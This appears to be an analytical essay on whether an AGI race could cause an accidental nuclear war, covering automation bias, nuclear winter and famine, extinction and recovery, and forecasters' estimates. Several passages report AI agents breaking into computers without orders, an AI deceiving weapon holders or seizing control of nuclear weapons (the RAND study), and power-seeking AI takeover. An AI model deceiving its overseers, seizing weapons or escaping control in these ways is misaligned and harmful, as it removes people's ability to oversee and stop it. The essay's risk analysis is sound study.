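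The promises may still be useful because they are easy to keep. A state whose submarines can survive an attack gives up almost nothing by leaving the decision to launch to people. Asking Russia to make the same promise might reveal whether it still relies on automation, or lead to a discussion of how Perimeter works.

### When the human relies on AI advice

A person who must approve every launch is said to be "in the loop". This requirement prevents a machine from firing by itself, but AI could still draw up that person's options and recommend one. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to carry out an AI system's proposals with so little thought that the system is effectively in charge.

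People may not notice how much they rely on AI advice. The Bulletin article describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers there had been other evidence, when there had been none. A president who deferred to an AI might likewise sincerely believe he had made up his own mind. An AGI that had outperformed human advisers for years would be even harder to overrule.

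Advice from AI could nevertheless prevent a mistaken launch. Let e be the chance that the AI wrongly treats a false alarm as a real attack, f the chance that the leader launches after this wrong advice, and g the chance that the leader launches even though the AI correctly calls the alarm false. The chance that a false alarm leads to a launch is then:

P(launch | false alarm) = e × f + (1 − e) × g

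Suppose, using invented figures, that a leader without AI would launch in 5% of false alarms. With AI, the leader follows wrong advice to launch half the time and launches against correct advice 1% of the time. AI then lowers the risk of a mistaken launch if it is wrong in fewer than about 8% of false alarms. If a crisis makes the leader follow wrong advice 90% of the time, that limit falls to about 4.5%. Some automation bias is therefore compatible with a lower risk if the AI is accurate enough. A promise of human control does not determine whether AI raises or lowers the risk, because a person gives the order in all of these cases.

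A stricter rule could cover advice as well as launches. Governments could let AI look for signs that an alarm is false but forbid it to recommend a nuclear strike. This would keep much of the benefit of using AI and make it harder for a leader to defer to a machine's recommendation to strike. But officers who were used to the system finding faults might take its failure to find one as confirmation that the attack was real.

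## Whether nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe

A nuclear war that began by accident could stop after a few explosions or continue until both sides had used most of their weapons. A war at the lower end would kill millions of people, but governments, factories and farms would keep working in most of the world. A larger war might cause civilisation to collapse, with all of these failing almost everywhere and survivors living on what they could grow or find nearby. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

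Even a war that killed 5 billion of the world's roughly 8 billion people would leave 3 billion alive, about the world's population in 1960. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) review the research on what could kill everyone. They think nuclear war is unlikely to do so directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Their judgement depends largely on how a war would affect the climate.

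### From burning cities to famine

Most deaths from blast, heat and local fallout would occur in the countries under attack. Nuclear winter, a period of darkness and cold caused by smoke from burning cities, could kill people everywhere else. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the scientists who first modelled it in the early 1980s predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer. Larger studies later in the decade predicted less extreme cold, but still a catastrophe.

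In 2021 the US Congress ordered a new review of the evidence, published as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It traces these effects step by step, starting with fire. The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires. The blast can also blow out flames, though it may leave smouldering rubble that burns later. If there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose strong updraft carries smoke high into the atmosphere. Where fuel is sparser, the fire is more likely to spread downwind as a moving front.

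Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which lifts the soot higher and helps keep it aloft.

Less sunlight then reaches the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, so the oceans could stay cold for decades after the smoke has gone. Rainfall patterns change within two weeks. Nitrogen oxides and smoke damage the ozone layer, which exposes plants and animals to more ultraviolet light. Crops get less light, warmth and rain than farmers planned for. In the worst cases, the light available to marine plants could fall by half.

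Each added layer of soot would block less sunlight than the one before, so doubling the soot would not double the harm. If the first layer blocks half the sunlight, the second blocks half of what remains, or a quarter of the original, and the third blocks an eighth. An error in the estimated amount of soot therefore matters less in the most extreme scenarios than in moderate ones.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, estimated how many people would starve in six scenarios where a nuclear war put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They used climate, crop and fishery models to calculate the calories available in each country after people had eaten the stored food. In these scenarios, more than 5 million tonnes of soot caused mass food shortages, and in almost all countries livestock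 and fish could not make up for the lost crops.

The researchers estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Those last two countries have fewer than 500 million people combined, so the great majority of the dead would be from other countries. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, 2025) cites the same work for the estimate that up to about 90% of the world's staple crops could be lost in the worst year.

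These estimates assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere. Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot as given, and that amount is the most disputed part of the argument.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a regional nuclear war and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that this team predicts a milder outcome because it expects less soot to form and spread. The two groups disagree mainly about fires and smoke. According to Ross, researchers largely agree that large amounts of soot at high altitude would cool the whole planet.

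The amount of soot can be written as a product:

S = A × F × b × e × h

Here A is the area that burns, F the fuel on each square metre, b the share of the fuel that burns, e the share of the burnt fuel that turns into soot, and h the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. Because these factors are multiplied, small disagreements about each can produce a very large disagreement about the total. Suppose one team expects a war to put 150 teragrams of soot into the stratosphere, and another team halves every factor. The second team gets 150 / 32, or about 4.7 teragrams, just below the level at which Xia and colleagues predict mass shortages. The two teams could agree about the number of warheads and the physics of the climate, yet one would expect billions of deaths from famine and the other might expect no global famine.

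None of the five factors is well known. The National Academies committee found that scientists have poorer data on fuel in cities than in forests and grassland. Historical city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and fire safety standards have changed. Nobody knows how well collapsed buildings would burn or how much firefighters could do. The proportions of black and organic carbon in soot from a burning modern city are also very uncertain, and they matter because black carbon absorbs more sunlight. The committee also called the removal of soot by rain "a major unknown".

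The table sets out the assumptions that make the forecasts better or worse, including some about how people would respond.

| Assumption | Points to a worse famine | Points to a milder one |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Dense cities full of material that burns | Sparse suburbs, or rubble that burns poorly |
| Fire | Separate fires merge into firestorms | Fires spread in lines with the wind |
| Rain | Most soot gets through the clouds | Rain washes most soot out on the way up |
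| Targets | City centres and oil facilities | Missile silos and remote bases |
| Scale | Both sides use whole arsenals | Both sides hold many weapons back |
| Trade | Governments ban food exports | Exporters keep selling |
| Adaptation | Farmers plant the same crops as before | Farmers switch quickly to hardier crops |

The choice of targets could be especially important in an accidental war. A president who believed a false alarm might order an attack mainly on missile silos, which have few buildings around them to burn. Explosions near the ground would cause intense local fallout, which Congress left out of the review. But command centres, ports and airfields are often in or near cities, and the country attacked by mistake would choose its own targets when it retaliated.

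The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one, to give researchers common starting points. The largest uses about as many warheads as are on high alert today, while many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands. The committee assumed that a country would fire only half its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against other countries.

The committee did not run its own climate models or estimate a death toll for its scenarios. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about how leaders would use the weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The uncertainty grows with each step. It recommended that different research teams run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming, to see where their results differ.

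Ross sees institutional interests behind the dispute. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while their critics have tended to work at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The same division appeared in the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker by disrupting the climate, an outcome some researchers now call "self-assured destruction". Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory replied that there was too much uncertainty to know.

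Ross accuses the laboratories of keeping their distance from civilian researchers instead of working with them to design tests that both would accept. That is a good reason to want the two groups to work together, but where a scientist works is not evidence of how much soot a burning city produces. Ross also accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027, the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

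A famine that kills billions is a serious possibility after a large nuclear war, but it has not yet been established that one would follow. The case for famine is weakest for small wars, which could cause only a few poor harvests if the soot has been even modestly overestimated.

### Who would still have food

Even with the same amount of soot, the number of deaths would depend on how people shared the remaining food. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world's normal harvest could keep 12 billion people alive if nobody wasted any or fed it to animals. The table shows how many of today's 8 billion people the harvest after a war could feed, first with perfect sharing and then if hoarding, spoilage and animal feed took a third of the food.

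| Fall in the harvest | Perfect sharing | A third lost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Everyone | 6 billion |
| 50% | 6 billion | 4 billion |
| 90% | 1.2 billion | 0.8 billion |

Sharing food would prevent a famine if the harvest fell by a quarter. After a 90% fall, most people would starve unless they found other sources of food, however fairly governments shared the harvest. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that measures such as reducing food waste would have only a limited effect.

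Other researchers are studying "resilient foods", which people could still produce in large amounts after a disaster had blocked the sun or wrecked industry. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether these foods could provide a balanced diet after a war that put 150 teragrams of soot into the atmosphere. It warns that the answer depends on how much industry, energy and trade survive, since the Covid-19 pandemic caused substantial disruption and governments can adopt policies that make shortages worse.

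Some countries would be much better placed than others. All the scenarios that the National Academies committee considered take place in the Northern Hemisphere. New Zealand is far from the likely targets and normally exports large amounts of food. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of what New Zealand could grow in a nuclear winter, makes the harsh assumption that all its foreign trade stops. This would keep its food at home but cut off imported fuel and machinery. A country that normally imports much of its food would lose that food as well.

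### Could nuclear weapons kill everyone?

Three researchers at RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, addressed this question in their 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

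They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and even an attack on the places with the most flammable material would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

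Arithmetic supports the point about explosions. To kill everyone directly, each warhead would have to kill about 650,000 people on average, and no two warheads could be wasted on the same city. The asteroid comparison is weaker, because a smaller disaster might still kill off humanity. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that some scholars think groups of people would survive even an impact of that size.

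The RAND team took engineered diseases and powerful greenhouse gases more seriously. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, though an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Producing a few hundred million tonnes of certain greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. All of this would take deliberate, sustained effort. Vermeer writes that "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident", which is directly relevant to accidental nuclear war.

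The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes the RAND report's analysis of how AI could lead to nuclear use. A government might give AI a role in nuclear decisions, or AI might deceive people with authority over the weapons or gain unauthorised control of them. The researchers found "no plausible way" for any of these to cause extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that the researchers had asked the wrong question, because an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had taken control of the world could then cause human extinction by any method, over any length of time. The group also objected that the researchers could not know that a superintelligence would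 use only the three methods they had examined.

This is a strong reply to anyone who cites the study as evidence against AI takeover. But it hardly affects the conclusion about nuclear weapons, because after an accidental war no victor would be planning to hunt down the survivors. The group found the nuclear conclusion "hardly comforting", since the researchers took two of the three routes to nuclear use seriously and denied only that the resulting war would cause extinction.

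A more important limitation for accidental war is that the RAND team considered only extinction. They acknowledge that a collapsed society would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction could still be likely even if enough people survived the war to continue the species.

### Would the survivors recover?

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. How long it would take depends on how fast their numbers grew. If a population of P₀ grows at a yearly rate g, it reaches P after:

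t = ln(P / P₀) / ln(1 + g)

At 1% growth a year, 3 billion survivors would become 8 billion in about a century. A group of 5,000 growing at 0.5% a year would take about 2,900 years to reach 8 billion, and almost 29,000 years at a tenth of that rate. Even the famine that Xia and colleagues predict would leave a population far closer to 3 billion than to 5,000.

A small population could die out in a natural disaster while recovering. But humans and their ancestors survived most of their history in small groups without modern technology. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on this record, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. That puts the risk below about 0.3% over 2,900 years and below about 3.3% over 29,000 years.

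These figures may be too reassuring for a world after a nuclear war. They leave out man-made dangers, and the risk analyst Seth Baum has warned that the estimate ignores how natural disasters could interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Survivors from cities, unlike people who have always lived this way, would have to learn to hunt or farm without machinery during a famine. A comment on the forum post *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* adds that a war could lead to the release of other weapons, including biological ones, while disrupting defences against them. The commenter still considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

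History offers some evidence that societies can recover from enormous losses. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population without stopping its growth for long. Hiroshima is a large city again, though it had the rest of Japan to help rebuild it. After Europeans reached the Americas, epidemics killed about 90% of the indigenous population, by one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. The survivors' descendants still live there, but colonisers destroyed or took over many indigenous states. None of these cases shows whether a technological society can recover with no one outside to help or conquer it.

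Survivors might also struggle to rebuild industry because earlier generations have already used up much of the coal and ore that people could reach with simple tools. But survivors would not have to rediscover science, and the ruins would contain large amounts of refined metal. If places such as New Zealand kept their universities, power stations and farms, a complete loss of modern knowledge would be very unlikely.

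Permanent collapse is therefore hard to rule out, but it is also hard to say what would make a collapse permanent. Humanity could take a thousand years to recover and still have most of its future ahead, so an existential catastrophe would require a permanent obstacle to recovery. The climate damage would probably not be one, because soot falls out of the stratosphere within years. The National Academies committee does mention the possibility of long-lasting ice-age conditions if cooling spread snow and ice that reflected more sunlight into space. Even those conditions need not be permanent or fatal, since people lived through the last ice age.

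### Tyranny and a more careless return to AI

A society could also recover its population and technology but lose its freedom. The National Academies committee expects that a war could lead governments to restrict civil liberties. They would have to ration food and control borders, and some leaders would find reasons to keep their emergency powers. The forum commenter worries that modern liberal democracy depends partly on luck, and that a different kind of politics might replace it after a war that wrecked the present nuclear powers.

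Bad government after a nuclear war would become an existential catastrophe only if it lasted. Dictatorships have so far ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the support of their soldiers and officials. A ruler who used AI to police the population would depend less on soldiers and officials, so a tyranny that began in a post-war emergency might last much longer than earlier ones. This would require AI development to survive the war or resume after it.

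In a footnote to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers whether a nuclear war could be good for humanity's long-term prospects by stopping it before it built something worse. He thinks this is theoretically possible but gives it little weight. He thinks a nuclear war would set the world economy back a long way, but would come nowhere near killing everyone and would not destroy most technological progress. He also thinks the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with more reason to rush to build powerful AI and less interest in caution or a pause.

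The effect of a war on existential risk therefore includes its effect on everything that comes later. Let x be the chance that the war kills everyone, r₁ the chance that the survivors later suffer an existential catastrophe, and r₀ the chance of one if there had been no war. The risk that the war adds is:

x + (1 − x) × r₁ − r₀

Suppose, for illustration, that x is 0.1% and r₀ is 10%. If the war left a more hostile world and r₁ were 13%, the war would add about 3.1 percentage points to the total risk, nearly all of it through what the survivors did. If the war made the survivors more careful and r₁ were 8%, the total risk would fall by about 1.9 points. The war would still be terrible because of the people it killed, even if it lowered the chance of extinction.

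Cotton-Barratt's argument is plausible, but he offers no historical evidence for it, and the record after the Second World War is mixed. Governments founded the United Nations within months of the end of fighting in Europe, but the United States and the Soviet Union soon began a nuclear arms race. A war that began because of an AI error might turn the public against military AI. It might also convince each government that its country had suffered because its AI was not good enough.

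The scale of the war could determine whether governments mainly made agreements about AGI or raced to build it. A large war would probably destroy many of the chip factories, data centres and power stations that AI development needs. Survivors might then have decades to make agreements before anyone could build AGI, although hunger and distrust could make this difficult. After an exchange of only a few warheads, most of the AI industry would survive, and governments that had just seen deterrence fail could speed up their AI projects within weeks.

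## How this route compares with other routes from AGI to catastrophe

Accidental nuclear war is one of several ways AGI could lead to catastrophe. Another is takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers also worry that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, or help a ruler build a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. Accidental nuclear war fits best under the AI race. But the paper describes the race as competition that drives people to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it, and a nuclear war over AGI would not require either.

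### Four routes compared

| | Accidental nuclear war | AI takeover | AI-assisted pandemic | Lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must be able to do | Perhaps nothing, if states only expect AGI | Outmanoeuvre people and stop them from shutting it down | Help someone design, make or spread a pathogen | Watch a population and replace many soldiers and officials |
| Steps between AI and the harm | Many: race, crisis, trigger, launch, global effects | Few, once AI escapes control | Few, but someone must release the pathogen | Several: a ruler takes power, AI protects it, no rival ends it |
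| Likely severity | Up to billions of deaths, with extinction unlikely | Possibly extinction | From a local outbreak to near-extinction | Perhaps few deaths, but a permanent loss of freedom |
| Evidence so far | Real false alarms and crises, none caused by an AGI race | AI agents that broke into computers without orders, but no takeover | Natural pandemics and laboratory leaks, but no known AI-assisted pandemic | Dictatorships that use AI surveillance, but none that has proved permanent |
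| What would prevent it | More time for decisions, crisis channels, a slower race | Reliable ways to control AI, or limits on building it | Safeguards on AI, early detection, clean air, fast vaccines | Limits on surveillance, and power spread among many people |

Accidental nuclear war requires less from AI than the other routes do because the weapons already exist. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compared AI's effects on nuclear weapons with swarms of lethal drones, asking which could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. By one estimate they cite, a drone attack that killed 100,000 people might cost only $40 million, but they doubted that states would soon build enough drones to kill millions, and they judged nuclear weapons the greater danger. The war in Ukraine has since greatly increased drone production, which weakens their argument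 about supply, but a single missile submarine can still do more damage than any existing swarm.

The number of steps between AGI and a catastrophe affects how easily people can foresee the danger. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes first-order risks, which follow directly from what AI does, from second-order risks, which are unintended consequences of an earlier effect. If AI puts millions of people out of work, for example, the unemployment is a first-order effect and any political breakdown that follows is a second-order one. A terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon poses a first-order risk. By these definitions, a nuclear war that grows out of an AGI race is a second-order risk.

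AI companies mostly test for direct dangers, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. They can measure a model's knowledge of biology before releasing it, but no test of the model can show how much its release will frighten a rival government.

AI takeover is the route that most directly threatens extinction, according to Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*. An AI in control could go on harming survivors, whereas a nuclear war or a pandemic would end. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, as Scientific American points out. A lasting tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people.

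The evidence is best for the nuclear route, at least for its later steps, because false missile warnings and confrontations between nuclear powers have already happened. AI's part in a pandemic is less certain. In the 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord expects language models to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen, but sees this as speeding up an existing trend. According to Chin, as of September 2025 there were no credible claims that AI models had suggested new ways to develop biological weapons.

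Some ways of preventing these catastrophes require no understanding of AI. Ord is hopeful about better air filtration in shared buildings and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone shows symptoms. Both would work whether the pathogen came from nature, a laboratory or a terrorist using a chatbot. A direct line between leaders would help during a false alarm, whatever its cause. Preventing takeover, however, requires either a reliable way to control AI more capable than its makers, which nobody yet has, or an agreement not to build it.

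### What forecasters estimate

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6. His figures were 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

Two years later, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers published the results in 2023 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The table combines figures from the institute's post on nuclear risk and its post on AI risk, which it wrote with the researcher Rose Hadshar. "Extinction" includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The experts in each column specialise in that subject.

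| Median estimate, except Ord's | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020): existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Superforecasters (2022): extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Experts (2022): extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (2022): death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
| Experts (2022): death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 12% |

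All three sources consider AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction or an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear weapons, and both groups in the tournament put it at about five times. However, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

Dividing the extinction forecasts by the forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity gives a rough idea of how survivable people expected each disaster to be. By this measure, superforecasters expected about 2% of nuclear catastrophes and about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, while experts expected about 7% and 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of the disagreement about nuclear extinction to different views of nuclear winter.

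The remaining routes are harder to compare. Superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction by 2100, while Ord gave them a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Nobody in the tournament estimated the risk of permanent tyranny. Ord included it among "other" man-made dangers, along with nanotechnology and aliens, and gave the whole group a 1 in 50 chance.

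There are good reasons to doubt all these numbers. The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how they did not converge in most categories. Only 13 nuclear specialists answered the questions about nuclear catastrophe. Superforecasters have good records on questions about the next year or two, but those records may be weak evidence of how well they can judge the year 2100. The answers also depend on wording. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, the answers fell by a factor of about a million.

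The forecasts are also old. Participants made their last changes in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When asked in a follow-up survey to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Anyone who now expects AGI much sooner would probably have to raise the original figures.

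Ord concluded in 2024 that nuclear risk had risen, citing the war in Ukraine, the coming end of New START and a collapse in funding for arms control work. He explained that he had not rated the existential risk higher in 2020 because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, and there was no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. He worried that larger arsenals could change this.

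Ord was hopeful about AI because language models had learned a great deal about human values from what they read and did not have to be agents that act on their own, but he was alarmed that the largest companies in the world were now racing each other. His reasons for hope have since weakened, because companies have turned language models into agents and some of these have broken into other organisations' computers.

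Newer estimates of AI risk differ even more widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a study of why 22 forecasters and experts disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of 142 people for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) was 2% in October 2025. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His daily work on the problem gives this estimate some weight, but it is one person's opinion.

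### Counting the same war twice

A nuclear war that began because of AI could be counted under both AI and nuclear weapons in these forecasts. The tournament attributed deaths to nuclear weapons if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without the weapons, regardless of who or what started the war. According to Hadshar, some participants also named nuclear weapons as a way AI might cause a catastrophe.

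Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 4%, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, and the chance of a nuclear war caused by AI is 1%. If the first two figures both include that war, the total risk is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5%. Simply adding the two figures would count that war twice and give 6%.

Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five things that Ord's category of "unaligned AI" might cover, including AI that does what its operators want but destabilises nuclear strategy as a side effect. Aird could not tell which of them Ord had included. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI includes the risk from this side effect, adding a separate estimate would count it twice. If the risk belongs under nuclear war instead, it must be smaller than 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war of any cause.

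When the aim is prevention, it can be correct to count the same war as both an AI risk and a nuclear risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that would happen only if governments were racing to AGI and also kept missiles ready to launch on warning. Ending either the race or launch on warning would remove the whole 1%. A specialist in AI policy and a specialist in nuclear policy could each correctly claim to be working on a 1% risk, but solving both problems would remove only 1% in total.

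### The argument for taking the route seriously

The case for working on accidental nuclear war as a risk from AGI depends on five premises:

1. The chance of nuclear war in any year is already large enough to matter.
2. A race to AGI could change that chance greatly within a few years.
3. Nobody can be confident that the change would be for the better.
4. A large nuclear war would kill a vast number of people and might be an existential catastrophe.
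5. Governments can reduce the danger without making another catastrophe much more likely.

If all five are true, the route deserves serious work, although another route might deserve more. Cotton-Barratt, who makes a similar argument about AI takeoff, is unsure whether misaligned AI, lasting totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the largest risk associated with AI. He still thinks the world should pay more attention to misaligned AI than it does now.

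The first premise has the most support, from the record of crises and expert forecasts. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a statistical analysis of close calls, puts the hazard for a civilisation with nuclear weapons on high alert at 0.1% to 1% a year, but finds that the danger seems to have fallen substantially since the Cold War. The second premise is the weakest because it relies on theories of war and on what leaders might believe about a technology that does not exist yet.

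### A long chain of unlikely steps

A critic could object that this route requires too many steps. States must race, fall into a crisis, receive a false alarm or misread an attack, and then launch. If each step is unlikely, the probability of all of them happening is very small. For example, a 20% chance of a crisis, a 10% chance that it produces a trigger and a 5% chance that the trigger leads to a launch give only a 0.1% chance of war. If 1% of such wars are existential, the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is 0.001%.

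This arithmetic is sound, but the answer is much higher if each step makes the next more likely, as when a crisis makes a false alarm more convincing. If the chance of a trigger in a crisis is 50% and the chance of a launch is 20%, the chance of war rises twentyfold, to 2%.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, according to which small failures in complicated, closely connected systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Ten independent routes to war, each with a 0.5% chance, would together create an almost 5% chance of war.

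The argument for AI takeover is a chain as well. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, broke it into steps and estimated their chances by 2070, as Hadshar reports:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
- Building AI that does not seek power is much harder than building AI that does but still looks attractive to use (40%).
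- Some of this AI seeks power and causes over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives about 14%. After further steps, Carlsmith arrived at 5% for an existential catastrophe. The number of steps therefore does not show which danger is greater. The most important difference between the two chains is at the end, because a successful takeover would probably be an existential catastrophe, while most nuclear wars would probably not be.

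### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

AI might improve warning systems, help governments verify treaties and keep unauthorized people from obtaining weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons if put to suitable uses, such as controlling access to them. It considers a use less risky when people have time to review the results and can isolate a failing system. If such benefits outweighed the dangers, AI would make accidental war less likely.

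Even an equal chance of a large benefit or a large harm is bad news, however, as Cotton-Barratt's example of a tenfold rise or fall shows. Suppose the present chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year. If h is the yearly chance, the chance of at least one war in ten years is:

P = 1 − (1 − h)¹⁰

The table applies this to several invented cases.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance within ten years |
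|---|---|
| 0.5%, as at present | about 5% |
| 5%, ten times higher | about 40% |
| 0.05%, ten times lower | about 0.5% |
| An even chance that it is 5% or 0.05% | about 20% |
| 5% for two years, then 0.05% for eight | about 10% |

The average in the fourth case is four times the present risk, because a tenfold fall can remove at most the 5 points that exist now, while a tenfold rise adds 35. The expected risk would stay the same only if the chance of a rise were about 11% and the chance of a fall 89%. A critic could therefore be right that AI will probably make nuclear war less likely, and the expected risk could still rise.

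The last case combines both effects. Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to arrive before people have helpful AI tools that they trust enough to use. If two dangerous years came before eight very safe ones, the risk over the decade would be about twice what it is now, even though AI had made the world much safer by the end. Bringing the useful tools forward by a year would then matter a lot.

If a nuclear war is assumed to have a 1% chance of being existential, the 20% chance of war implies a 0.2% existential risk, compared with 0.05% at present. AI would therefore add about 0.15 percentage points of existential risk over ten years. These figures cover every kind of nuclear war, so the part due to accidents would be smaller.

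A tenfold rise may be too pessimistic. In the survey published by Open Nuclear Network (2024), nuclear experts thought the risk was spread fairly evenly over five conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. An AGI race would mainly affect China and the United States. If that conflict accounts for a fifth of the 0.5% annual risk, or 0.1%, it would have to become 46 times as dangerous to raise the total tenfold by itself. If the race only doubled the risk from that conflict, the ten-year chance of nuclear war would rise from about 5% to about 6%.

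The race could spread to other conflicts, since Russia might also fear for its deterrent and North Korea might fear an attack by American AI-guided weapons. But the argument depends heavily on the second premise, as the fivefold division shows. Expected risk would increase greatly only if there were a real chance that AGI would transform relations between nuclear powers, and a modest increase in tension over Taiwan would not be enough.

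### If most people would survive

Because nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction, it makes sense to rank it below takeover as an existential risk if takeover is reasonably likely. This doesn't justify ignoring nuclear war, which can rank above takeover when the risks are compared by number of deaths.

Suppose AI takeover has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years and would kill all 8 billion people. Suppose also that AGI raises the chance of nuclear war in the same period by 15 percentage points, as in the even-chance case, and that such a war would kill a billion people on average. If 1% of nuclear wars are existential catastrophes, takeover adds 1 percentage point of existential risk and nuclear war adds only 0.15. But expected deaths are 80 million from takeover and 150 million from the added risk of nuclear war.

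The choice between these measures is partly moral. People who care most about all the generations that might come will give extinction far more weight than a disaster from which humanity recovers, while those who care mainly about people alive today will see less difference in importance between the two.

Takeover would be the larger danger on both measures if Hubinger's 10% were used instead of 1%.

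### Is politics the real cause?

Some specialists object to calling accidental nuclear war a risk from AI. AI Frontiers argues that armed forces are adopting AI to save money, time and staff, and are under no such pressure in nuclear decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. On this view, a nuclear war would result from leaders' decisions, and AI would at most be a background factor.

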